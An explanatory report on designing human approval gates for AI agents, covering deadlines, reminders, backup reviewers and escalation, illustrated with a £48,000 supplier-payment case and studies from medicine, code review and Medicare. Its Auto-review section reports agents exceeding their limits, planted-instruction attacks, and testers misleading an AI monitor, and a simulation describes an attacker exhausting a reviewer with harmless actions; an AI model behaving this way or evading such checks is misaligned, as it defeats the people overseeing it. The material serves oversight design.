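For the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies to pay for more staff, and in return it accepted deadlines. A March 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared drugs approved close to a deadline with other drugs. It counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the drug later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

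The FDA replied that the study contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted he and his colleagues had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records were missing some too. He published his data and corrected the figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both the original and corrected figures.

| | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
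|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, original study | 14% | 3% |
| Severe safety problems, corrected | 15% | 5% |
| Number of drugs, corrected (1993 to 2005) | 88 | 226 |

The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to one to three to one. In absolute terms, the comparison is between roughly 13 drugs and 11, so a handful of omitted warnings could change the result substantially. Drugs may also reach the deadline because they are hard to assess, and such drugs may cause more problems however long the FDA reviews them.

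Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with other colleagues, more years of data and a wider set of safety problems. They found that the FDA's decisions piled up just before the deadlines, and that these late approvals again had higher rates of problems afterwards. To get closer to cause and effect, they used matching, which compares drugs that are alike in other respects, but they accepted the usual limits of observational data. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that the last stage of review, when officials settle label warnings and risk management plans, suffered most.

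*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, rejects this finding. They say that the 2012 analysis has clear errors in its data and omits obvious explanations other than the deadline. After correcting the data and including those explanations, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Neither side was neutral, since Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study and Carpenter was defending his own work.

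The evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together is stronger than the evidence that they make drugs less safe. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found surges in approvals even before informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or a national holiday. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.64% of their approvals in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. Officials may simply want to finish pending work before these dates.

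Carpenter and colleagues explain convincingly why someone might rush a decision even if that makes it worse. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the penalty follows quickly, whereas a poor decision may take years to show up and may never be traced to haste. A finance reviewer whose manager receives a weekly list of missed deadlines is in the same position. Approving a supplier payment in the 59th minute keeps the reviewer off the list, and any fraud is discovered later.

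This is a reason not to judge reviewers by whether they meet the response deadline. The deadline is meant to get each request to somebody who can answer it, and a reviewer who lets a request go because they can't check it in time has done the right thing. It also helps to compare decisions made in the last few minutes of each turn with earlier ones. If reviewers approve far more requests in those minutes, or if people reverse those decisions more often, the deadline may be too short. But the difficult requests may also take longest, as with the drugs, so somebody has to read a sample of the late decisions.

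### When more requests mean worse reviews

A reviewer who has enough time to review one request may not have enough attention to review three hundred. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines how this affects an approval gate for a coding agent. Its results come from measurements of language models and from a simulation, not from measurements of people reviewing requests.

Turan started with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Many were deliberately difficult, such as disguised harmful commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Any action above a chosen score went to a reviewer. On this set, the scoring was so poor that catching every dangerous action meant also sending the reviewer almost every safe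 one.

The reviewer was simulated by a formula. Writing K for the number of requests that the reviewer can handle while fresh, and ℓ for the number they have seen so far, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − K))

The reviewer is perfect for the first K requests, loses two percentage points with each one after that, and never drops below 20%. Turan then varied the share of actions that went to the reviewer.

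| Requests before the simulated reviewer tires (K) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Past a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions let more dangerous ones through. Turan says this follows from assuming a reviewer who tires and isn't a finding about real people. The percentages are also high because the automatic scoring was weak and the cases were hard.

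In another simulation, an attacker hid one harmful action among harmless ones. With K at 25, a system that sent 88% of harmless actions for review had a 40% chance of letting the harmful one through after 50 harmless actions. A system that sent only 26% kept the chance at zero until there were about 100. After that, the simulated reviewer tired under the more selective system too, so that system only increased the number of harmless actions the attacker needed.

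In a separate test, Turan measured how far three reviewers agreed about which actions are risky. The reviewers were again language models, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

A finance team can't use the paper to work out how many requests a person can review well in a day, because the simulated reviewer starts out flawless and never recovers after a break, unlike real people. But the queueing formula ignores fatigue and assumes that the fortieth review of the day is as good as the first. In the earlier example, each of the two reviewers handles an average of five requests an hour, or 40 in an eight-hour day. If they began to tire after about 25 reviews, Turan's middle value, that would happen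 around five hours into the day, while response times still looked normal.

Short deadlines add to this load, since a system set to try five times can send five prompts for one decision. A company with tired reviewers might therefore do better to set longer deadlines for routine requests and keep short ones for cases where an hour matters.

### The times for the supplier payment

On Friday evening the company still has 63 hours left, so an hour matters little, but a short first deadline makes sense because the first reviewer may be away. The reviewer has until 19:40, which is long enough to see a message and try the supplier's number. If the reviewer hasn't acted by then, only one more person has to look at the request that night.

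The final deadline is 10:00 on Monday. Whoever has the request that morning needs to be at work from 9:00, when the supplier's office opens, with no other work until they have made the call. If the company thinks an hour is too short, it can ask the supplier to wait until the end of the day for payment, or arrange a faster transfer. Either would allow a later deadline without shortening the review.

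## Reminders and reassignment to a backup reviewer

On Friday evening, the software sends the request for the £48,000 payment to one named reviewer for acknowledgement, with a reminder if they don't respond. After an hour, it withdraws the request and sends it to a backup reviewer. The timeline below uses invented times for the backup's turn.

| Time | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 18:40 | Emails the request to the named reviewer and asks for an acknowledgement |
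| 19:10 | Sends the reviewer one reminder by text message |
| 19:40 | Withdraws the request from the reviewer and sends it to the backup |
| 20:10 | Sends the backup one reminder |
| 20:40 | Passes the request to someone with more authority if the backup has not acknowledged it |

The reviewer is on leave, so the first hour is wasted. If the company's calendar shows the leave, the software can skip the reviewer and ask the backup at 18:40. The software should still keep the timers, because people forget to update their calendars, fall ill or leave their phones at home.

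### Acknowledging and deciding

If a single timer covers both acknowledging a request and deciding it, the timer must allow for a careful review, so the software waits that long even when the reviewer is absent. With separate timers, the software can reassign the request as soon as the time for acknowledging it runs out. Let A be the time allowed for acknowledging a request and D the time for deciding it. If the first n − 1 of n reviewers are absent, the last one receives the request after (n − 1)(A + D) with one timer and after (n − 1)A with two.

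An urgent request might give each of three reviewers 10 minutes to acknowledge it and another 45 minutes to decide. If the first two don't respond, the request reaches the third after 110 minutes with a single timer covering both steps, or after 20 minutes with a separate timer for each step. The gain disappears if reviewers acknowledge requests and then do nothing, so the decision needs its own timer.

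*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) reports on 1,196 alerts at the clinics of a Houston hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). When a radiologist marked a scan as seriously abnormal, the electronic medical record alerted the clinician who had ordered it. Opening the alert counted as acknowledging it. After two weeks, nobody had opened 18.1% of the alerts.

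But opening an alert didn't mean the patient got further care. After four weeks, 7.3% of opened alerts still had no follow-up, such as another test or a call to the patient, compared with 9.7% of unopened alerts. That difference could be due to chance. *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record* (Singh and Thomas, 2010) reports a similar pattern for laboratory results, with 6.4% of opened alerts and 10.1% of unopened ones lacking timely follow-up.

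Opening an alert also removed it from the clinician's list, so a busy clinician could lose the reminder before acting on it. Singh and colleagues proposed keeping each alert on the screen until the clinician signs it and states what they have done. A payment request should likewise stay on the reviewer's list until they approve or refuse it.

Clinicians sometimes responded to a result without opening its alert. *Communication Outcomes of Critical Imaging Results in a Computerized Notification System* (Singh, Arora and colleagues, 2007), an earlier study at the same clinics, examined 368 unopened alerts. Clinicians had already responded to 293 of them, in some cases because the patient came in for a visit. The researchers could not confirm any follow-up for 45 of the study's 1,017 alerts.

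A decision can't go unnoticed in this way in an approval system, because the reviewer has to enter it at the gate. But the system can still treat a busy reviewer as absent. If the reviewer is on the phone to the supplier at 19:40 and hasn't acknowledged the request, the software will reassign it during the call. Reviewers should therefore be able to acknowledge a request with one tap in the message itself.

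### Claims and conflicting answers

When a reviewer acknowledges a request, they claim it, and the software stops asking other people. This prevents two people from doing the same work, but it also locks everyone else out if the reviewer forgets the request. The claim therefore has to expire when the decision timer runs out unless the reviewer renews it, like the kind of lock programmers call a lease.

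Suppose the backup acknowledges the supplier request at 19:50 on Friday. They can't phone the supplier until its office opens at 9:00 on Monday, and the final deadline is 10:00. If the backup's claim lapsed after an hour, the request would go round the finance team all weekend, when nobody could make the call. With no time limit on the claim, the company would have no reviewer if the backup were ill on Monday. The backup could instead extend the claim to 9:15 on Monday. If they haven't confirmed by then that they are making the call, someone else has 45 minutes to make it.

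Reassignment can also lead both reviewers to decide the same request. The first reviewer may find the email at 19:55 and press "approve" just as the backup, who has noticed something odd, presses "refuse". To prevent this, the software can number each assignment. The first reviewer's message is numbered 1 and the backup's is numbered 2, and after the reassignment at 19:40 the software accepts only decisions numbered 2. If the first reviewer presses a button in the old email, the software rejects the decision and shows who has the request now.

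The software must check the number, confirm that the request is still undecided and record the decision in a single step. Otherwise, it could accept two answers sent at the same moment by two people who share an assignment, or by one person who presses both buttons on different devices.

A reviewer whose request has been reassigned may still know something important. If they recognise a fraud and try to refuse the payment, the software should block it until the backup has read their reasons. A late approval can go to the backup as a comment.

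### What reminders achieve

The best evidence on reminders comes from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes before they go into use. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft with 12,356 proposed changes that had stayed open longer than a model predicted. One group got no reminder, another got a basic one, and a third got one addressed to whoever was holding up the change, sent only if nobody had worked on it for 24 hours.

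| Reminder | Number of changes | Average time until closed | Negative verdicts among people who gave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,856 | 197 hours | Not applicable |
| Basic | 4,117 | 113 hours | 53% |
| Addressed to the person holding up the change | 4,383 | 78 hours | 22% |

The system sent at most one reminder for each change, so the improvement didn't come from repeated reminders. The addressed reminder differed from the basic one in both target and timing, and the trial can't show which mattered more. Many complaints about an earlier version came from people who had worked on the change shortly before the reminder arrived.

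A company shouldn't expect as large an effect on AI approvals. Of 200 stalled changes the researchers examined, 130 were waiting for their author and 70 for a reviewer. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from reminding authors, and an agent that has asked for approval doesn't need reminding. The researchers also counted a change as closed if its author abandoned it. Maddila and colleagues didn't measure whether reminders made reviews worse, but acknowledge that some people may have rushed.

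Reminders also have no effect when the reviewer is away. The system in the trial recognised weekends and public holidays but not personal leave, so one developer received a reminder while on vacation and complained. Even after a reminder, 18% of the changes took more than a week to close.

Meta (2022) describes a similar tool called Nudgebot, which sends a chat message to the reviewers most likely to deal with a slow change. In an experiment, the average time in review fell by 7% and the proportion of changes that waited more than three days fell by 12%. The 7% is not directly comparable with Microsoft's larger result, because Meta's average includes all the changes that never needed a reminder, while Microsoft's covers only overdue ones.

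An emailed reminder may go unread in the same inbox as the original request. In *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, Meyer, Murphy and Singh tested reminders that did not rely on email alone. They looked for patients whose doctors had not followed up possible signs of cancer, and emailed the doctors. If the medical record showed no follow-up a week later, they phoned up to three times, and then informed the clinic's director. The trial covered 733 delayed cases, 369 of them in the group whose doctors received these messages, according to the medical news site Healio (2016).

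The messages shortened the time to a diagnostic evaluation. However, *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, notes that some doctors did not respond, which reduced the benefit and made backup strategies necessary.

A caller who speaks to somebody knows the message has arrived. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a paper on radiology reports, recommends a conversation for the more urgent findings, if only to confirm that someone has seen the report. In the 2009 Houston study, excluding patients admitted to hospital, 1.5% of findings lacked timely follow-up when the radiologist also spoke to a clinician, compared with 11.3% with only an electronic alert. The gap probably exaggerates the value of a call, because radiologists mostly called about emergencies, which clinicians would have treated quickly anyway.

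People will read only so many messages. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, a focus-group study of 44 VA staff, clinicians said they received many alerts and considered many of them unnecessary. I would rather a system send one reminder by a different method and then reassign the request to a backup reviewer than send the same email five times.

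### One person or several

If the request goes to the whole finance team at once, each person may leave it to the others, even though any of them could answer. Psychologists call this the bystander effect.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation (2023)* tested the effect of assigning code changes to a named person rather than a team, in an experiment with about 12,500 code authors at Meta. In one group, changes addressed only to a team went to that team as usual. In the other, the software assigned each such change to one person, picked at random from the three it ranked as the best reviewers. Naming an individual cut the time in review by 11.6%. The time people spent on the review itself didn't change significantly (p = 0.37), so there was no sign that they hurried, but the experiment didn't establish whether they missed more errors.

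A separate experiment in the same paper tested a way to spread reviews more evenly, but review times did not change. A company therefore can't assume that the least busy colleague will be the fastest backup.

The result from the Houston clinics is more worrying. When a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered a scan, the system also alerted the patient's regular doctor as a safeguard. An alert counted as opened if either the person who ordered the scan or the regular doctor opened it.

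| | One clinician alerted | Two clinicians alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 589 | 607 |
| Nobody opened the alert within two weeks | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| No timely follow-up within four weeks | 6.6% | 8.7% |

If two clinicians each independently left 12% of alerts unopened, both would miss the same alert only 1.4% of the time. The actual figure was 24%. When the researchers telephoned clinicians about missing follow-up, seven said, unprompted, that it was somebody else's responsibility.

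The comparison isn't a fair test of sending a second alert, however, because the two groups contained different people. Trainees left 49% of their alerts unopened, and they typically worked in the clinic no more than one day in two weeks. After adjusting for differences such as the type of clinician, Singh and colleagues still found that the odds of an unopened alert and the odds of no timely follow-up were each about twice as high with two recipients. The unadjusted difference in follow-up could have been chance (p = 0.17), so the evidence that patients received worse care is weaker than the evidence that more alerts went unopened.

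Both settings differ from AI approvals. Code reviewers and clinicians had days or weeks to respond, and most requests reached them during the working week. An unread medical alert also leaves a patient without care, while an unanswered payment request leaves the money in the account. But confusion over who is responsible isn't specific to medicine or programming, and a finance team could easily have the same problem on a Friday night.

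It is therefore better to ask one named person when there is time to ask a second if the first doesn't respond. When a server is failing and only 24 minutes remain for review, the software may have to alert several people at once. It can still make one of them responsible by requiring a reviewer to claim the case before deciding it, and by telling the others who has claimed it. Neither the Meta experiment nor the Houston studies tested group alerts combined with claiming.

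### Who can act as a backup

A backup needs the same authority as the first reviewer. A colleague who can approve payments of up to £10,000 can't take over a request for £48,000. The software should check the backup's approval limit before it reassigns the request, or the company will lose another hour on a reviewer who can't approve it.

The backup also needs the same evidence: the invoice, the old and new bank details, and the telephone number that was on file before the change. If the first reviewer has already called the supplier and got no answer, the backup should see that too. A backup who receives only "approval needed, £48,000" is likely to guess.

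The backup must also have had no part in making the request. A colleague who entered the new bank details or told the agent to pay the invoice would be checking their own work. In a small team, this may rule out the only other member with enough authority. The request should then go straight to a supervisor, since a backup who can't judge it independently would only delay it.

Somebody other than the absent reviewer should choose the backup. The Houston clinics taught clinicians to name a surrogate in the record before going away, but Singh and colleagues found five alerts in 2007 whose recipients couldn't be reached because they were away for a long time or had recently left. An administrator can keep a list of backups for each type of request and test it now and then with a harmless message. It also helps if the first reviewer and the backup don't take the same holidays.

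### A second AI system as the backup

A second AI system can act as the backup reviewer at any time and answer within seconds. OpenAI released one for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Codex normally runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Before Auto-review, any action outside those limits had to wait for the user's approval. Many users found this so frustrating that they turned the restrictions off or wrote very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let the agent run every command that began with "python".

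With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies each of these actions after considering what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects. If it denies an action, it gives Codex a reason, so that Codex can look for a safer way to do the task. The system stops the work after repeated denials.

OpenAI illustrates the results with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use.

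| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, only three of the 720 actions interrupted the user, whereas all of them would have under the old arrangement. This fits OpenAI's estimate that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

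The approvals are hard to interpret because the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 actions a careful person would have refused. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. That figure measures agreement with users, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand.

OpenAI measured safety largely on artificial cases because ordinary use contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far on its own initiative, such as weakening security or permanently deleting something. It denied 99.3% of actions in which planted instructions had led the agent to attempt one of three serious attacks. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test included other kinds of damage, such as deleting or altering data, although OpenAI considered most of the additional misses minor.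 On a harder monitoring test, Auto-review objected to at least one action in 96.1% of the dangerous sequences.

OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its testers misled the system into approving actions it should have stopped, and it isn't designed to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

A detection rate of 90% may be good enough for many coding tasks but too low for the supplier payment. In the earlier example, paying without a check lost £2,400 on average. An AI reviewer that caught 90% of frauds would reduce this to £240. Waiting until Monday at £100 a day costs about £264, so letting the AI approve the payment on Friday night would gain almost nothing. At a 99% detection rate, the expected loss would be £24 and immediate payment would look much better. OpenAI's tests involved coding agents, so they don't show which detection rate a finance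 team should use.

The figure is also likely to be lower for this request, because the second system would see the same invoice and the same email about new bank details as the first, and a convincing forgery could fool both. The second system's approval adds little unless it can obtain independent evidence, such as from a conversation with someone at the supplier.

The reviewer's absence doesn't make the AI any better at judging payments. If the company wouldn't let the AI approve £48,000 on a Tuesday morning, when the finance team is at work, it has no good reason to let the AI do so on a Friday night. If the AI is reliable enough to handle a certain type of request alone, it can do so all week. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta (2026)* describes RADAR, a system that takes this approach. RADAR replaces human review with automated checks for low-risk code changes, so that people can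 concentrate on the riskier ones.

An automated reviewer used in this way could make human backups much more dependable. The two-reviewer team in the earlier example received 10 requests an hour, and 28% of them waited more than half an hour. If an AI safely handled half of the requests, only about 0.7% of the rest would wait that long. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because people would be left with the difficult requests, which would take longer to review.

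On Friday night, the AI can compare the supplier's new bank details with earlier invoices, find the telephone number that was on file before the change, and give the backup both the comparison and the number. It could also refuse the payment if it found clear signs of fraud. If the evidence remains uncertain, it has to ask a person, as Auto-review did for three actions in 10,000. But at 20:40 neither the reviewer nor the backup has answered.

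## Escalation to supervisors and independent bodies

At 20:40 on Friday, the software passes the request for the £48,000 payment to the finance manager. Like the reviewer and the backup, the manager can't check the new bank details until the supplier's office opens at 9:00 on Monday. If escalation only added a third person who could approve the payment, it would achieve very little that night.

But the manager can do things that a backup of equal rank can't. They can tell a team member to start at 9:00 on Monday and make the call first. They can ask the supplier to accept payment at the end of the day, and then move the final deadline. They can also stop the agent from paying any other invoice with new bank details, in case the same fraudster has posed as several suppliers.

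Restricting the agent in this way is often enough. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists interventions short of a complete stop, including narrowing what an agent may do, changing a proposed action and undoing one that has taken effect. The company has to give the manager these controls in advance, since there may be no engineer to ask on a Friday night.

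### Late cases and grave cases

A request can go to a supervisor because time ran out or because the case is serious. If time ran out, the supervisor learns only that two people didn't answer. The payment may be trivial, and the supervisor may only need to find someone to deal with the request. The supervisor has to judge a serious case personally, so there is no reason to wait for a deadline before escalating it.

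An organisation needs one rule for escalating cases that have waited too long and another for escalating serious cases. If it has only a time limit, a suspected fraud stays with the most junior reviewer as long as that person answers promptly. Routine requests can wait indefinitely if only serious cases are escalated.

In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, says that a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may warrant human judgment. He suggests considering the effect on the customer, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. The same factors can help decide which cases need a senior person.

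AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds signals from the request itself, such as the time of day, how often similar requests have arrived and any recent anomalies. It recommends fixed rules for this classification because planted text could mislead a language model here too. A £48,000 payment to a changed account on a Friday evening would probably meet any sensible threshold, and the company could reasonably have sent it to the finance manager at 18:40.

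### Why staff don't escalate

Software can escalate a late request automatically, but fixed rules will miss some serious cases. A reviewer then has to recognise the problem and be willing to disturb a manager. Hospitals have tested whether a rule can make people do this.

Many hospitals have an emergency team that ward staff should call when a patient's pulse, breathing or other vital signs cross set limits. Hillman and colleagues' *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005), usually known as the MERIT trial, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team or carry on as before.

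| | Hospitals with the new team | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hospitals | 12 | 11 |
| Emergency calls per 1,000 admissions | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions per 1,000 admissions | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Staff called for help nearly three times as often under the new system. Yet they had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the limits and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that a rule can produce many more calls, but it can't show whether patients would have done better if staff had always followed it.

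*Nurses' attitudes to a medical emergency team service in a teaching hospital* (Jones, Baldwin and colleagues, 2006) surveyed about 350 nurses. Few gave fear of criticism as a reason for not calling the emergency team, though people may not admit to fear in a survey. Nearly three-quarters said they would call the doctor covering the ward before the team, although the hospital's protocol was to call the team. About four in five would call the team if they couldn't reach that doctor. These answers suggest that many nurses saw the team as a fallback for when the usual doctor was unavailable, and were more willing to escalate because a doctor didn't respond than because a patient was seriously ill.

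This is a reason for an approval gate to let software escalate a request whenever a recorded fact is enough to justify it. For other cases, reviewers need a button that sends the request to a supervisor without a written justification. A reviewer who has to explain why a payment looks odd may decide it isn't odd enough to escalate.

### How software passes a request upwards

AWS's guidance shows how to escalate a late request in Step Functions, Amazon's service for running a process as a series of steps called states:

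1. The workflow stores the evidence for the decision, including the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the possible consequences.
2. It creates a task token, a code that identifies this particular pause, sends the token to an approval application and stops.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses in the application, which returns the token with the answer.
4. If no answer arrives within the time limit, the workflow moves to an escalation state.
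5. In that state, it notifies secondary reviewers, escalates to management or falls back to a safe action, which typically means blocking the operation.

AWS presents the options in the last step as alternatives, so a developer could block the payment as soon as the first reviewer misses the deadline, without asking anyone else. To try the backup, then the manager, and block the payment only if neither responds, the developer has to build a separate wait for each person, with its own token and timer. If a state only notifies the manager, the manager has no way to answer. Cloudflare's sample code has much the same fault, because its escalation step only writes a line to a log.

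The evidence has to reach the manager too. AWS suggests short-lived links for reviewers who can't log in to the approval system. A one-hour link created at 18:40 won't open at 20:40, so each escalation needs a new link.

On-call software, which alerts engineers when a service fails, usually has a simpler rule. It alerts one person, waits a few minutes for an acknowledgement, then tries the next person on the list until somebody responds. The OASIS standard for office tasks lets a designer base escalation on both elapsed time and the facts of the case. In its example, when nobody starts an insurance claim in time, the software reassigns the claim only if it is large. For a smaller claim, it reminds the people who could take it and, if the claim is high priority, notifies the regional manager.

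| | Typical on-call software | OASIS standard |
|---|---|---|
| What starts an escalation | Nobody acknowledges the alert in time | Nobody starts or finishes the task in time, and any further condition is met |
| Who hears about it | The next person on a list | Whoever the rule names |
| Who has to act afterwards | Whoever acknowledges the alert | The same people after a notice, or new ones after a reassignment |
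| What stops further escalation | An acknowledgement | Starting the task cancels the start deadline, and closing it cancels all deadlines |

The on-call approach suits a failing server, which any competent engineer can handle. The conditions in the OASIS standard are useful for payments because a late request for £50 needs a different response from one for £48,000. However, the regional manager in the example only receives a notice, and the claim isn't reassigned. If each side assumes that the other will act, the notice may make things worse.

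The standard also allows an escalation to fail silently. If the software can't assemble the data that a notice needs, it skips the escalation and the task continues. A company that uses such a system should alert someone outside the escalation chain whenever an escalation fails.

Other products differ in whom they escalate to. Oracle's *Task Deadlines* describes escalation "up the management hierarchy", while the example in Informatica's *About task deadlines and escalations* notifies the task's owner after one missed deadline and a business administrator after the second. An administrator may be able to find another reviewer but have no authority to approve a payment. The reviewer's line manager may also lack that authority if they work outside finance. The software should look up who has authority over this type of request, because an organisation chart doesn't always show it.

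### The chance that nobody answers

Suppose that each of the three people in the chain answers in time with probability 0.8, and that their absences are independent. The chance that none of them answers in time is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or eight requests in a thousand, compared with one in five for a single person.

But people in the same company are often away at the same time. Suppose that in a further 5% of periods nobody can be reached at all, because of a public holiday or a failure of the messaging system. If s is the share of such periods, p the chance that one person answers at other times and n the number of people, the share of requests that nobody answers is

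U = s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

With three people, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or about 5.8%.

| People in the chain | Unanswered if absences are independent | Unanswered if nobody can be reached in 5% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |

The shared 5% accounts for most of the failures in a chain of three. A fourth person reduces the total only from 5.8% to 5.2%, and no number of extra people can bring it below 5%. Halving the shared absences while keeping the same three people reduces the total to 3.3%.

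Escalation levels that share a holiday, a time zone or a messaging system add little protection. If the reviewer, the backup and the finance manager all work in the same office and get requests through the same chat program, one bank holiday or outage makes all three unreachable. A manager in another country, or a telephone call that doesn't depend on the company's network, would help more than another colleague in the same office. The manager also needs a way to answer that works during the outage, since a phone call won't help if the approval page is down.

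The company can check for shared absences in its own records. AWS recommends logging when each reviewer received a request and when they responded. If each of the three reviewers misses about 20% of requests, but all three miss the same one far more often than 0.8% of the time, their absences aren't independent. This check requires requests that the software sent to all three. The company can create these by sending harmless test messages at night and at weekends as well as during working hours.

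Escalating requests by seriousness makes those that most need a person's judgment the least likely to get it in time, because fewer people have the authority to answer them. If only the finance manager and one director can approve payments above £40,000, 8.8% of these requests go unanswered on the same assumptions.

### When the supervisor makes things worse

A supervisor usually knows less about an individual case than the reviewer. The finance manager may never have dealt with this supplier and may not know that it always sends invoices from a different address. Reading the full file helps, but it takes time and can't replace experience with the supplier.

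When a review times out, the manager doesn't have to decide the case. It is often more useful to assign someone who can judge it, or to extend the deadline until that person is back. In a serious case, the manager can ask the reviewer for a recommendation and keep the final decision. The software should offer "assign" and "extend" next to "approve" and "refuse", because a busy manager who sees only the last two will tend to pick one of them.

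A supervisor may also approve requests just to clear the queue. This is a serious risk because managers answer for delays more directly than reviewers do. U.S. Bank's management, for example, limited its alerts to the number its staff could handle. Requiring a short reason for each approval may slow this down a little. It would be better for someone outside the team to read a sample of the supervisor's approvals and compare them with the reviewers' decisions on similar requests. If the supervisor approves nearly everything within a minute, escalation adds almost no review beyond approving requests automatically when no one responds.

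The supervisor may also receive too many requests. The two-reviewer team in the earlier example got 10 requests an hour, and 28% waited more than half an hour. If all of those went to the supervisor, about 22 would arrive in an eight-hour day and take nearly four hours at 10 minutes each. The actual total would be somewhat lower, because each escalated request shortens the queue for the others, but few managers can spare even half that time.

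Here the supervisor's authority to add staff matters more than the authority to decide requests. With a third reviewer, only about 0.5% of requests, or roughly two a week, waited more than half an hour. So when many requests are late at once, the software should send the supervisor one message with the number waiting and the age of the oldest, instead of 22 separate requests. If the supervisor only decides the late requests one by one, another 22 will be late the next day.

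Rules that escalate cases by gravity can also overload a supervisor if every department insists that its own cases are grave. Human oversight is already expensive. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that it made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. Supervisors' time costs even more, so it makes sense to check how often they change the outcome. If they almost never do for a certain type of request, that type can probably stay with the reviewers.

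### Escalation outside the organisation

None of these measures helps much if the whole organisation benefits from delay. An insurer that doesn't answer a patient's appeal keeps the money in the meantime, and a supervisor who takes over the appeal still works for the insurer. For Medicare Advantage plans, US law addresses this by requiring that unanswered appeals go to a reviewer outside the insurer.

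A patient whose Medicare plan refuses to cover a treatment can ask the plan to reconsider. If the plan upholds any part of its refusal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, according to *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS hires a contractor to do these reviews, which since 1 May 2026 has been C2C Innovative Solutions.

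C2C Innovative Solutions' *Medicare Health Plan Reconsideration Procedures Manual* (2026) explains that federal regulations treat a plan's missed deadline as a decision to uphold its refusal, so the plan must forward the case even though it has decided nothing. The patient doesn't have to notice the delay or file another appeal. The rule applies whether a person or software made the original refusal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets a similar rule for urgent appeals to Medicare's separate drug plans.

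The independent reviewer has deadlines of its own.

| Type of appeal | Plan's time limit | Independent reviewer's time limit | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedited, for an urgent need | 72 hours, plus 24 hours to send the file | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Drug that a doctor or clinic usually gives (Part B) | 7 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| Other treatment or equipment | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
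| Payment for care already received | 60 days | 60 days | 120 days |

The totals exclude postal delays and extensions, which can add up to 14 days at each stage for some appeals. Both sides must also act sooner if the patient's health requires it. Even so, a patient with an urgent need could wait a week after appealing, on top of the time the original refusal took. Independent review adds time, so it is too slow for a decision that somebody needs within the hour.

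The plan must send a file with the patient's arguments, the original refusal, the plan's own criteria and the relevant medical records. Doctors at C2C Innovative Solutions decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. If the plan sends more information later, the reviewer won't delay the case for it and may not consider it. According to the manual, missing evidence, especially medical records, would generally weaken the plan's case.

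The weak point is that the plan must report its own missed deadline. C2C uses the date a file arrives to check whether the plan was on time, so this check can't catch a plan that never sends the file. An organisation that copies this arrangement for automated decisions should have the software send the case to the independent body when the deadline passes, so that forwarding doesn't depend on the people who missed it.

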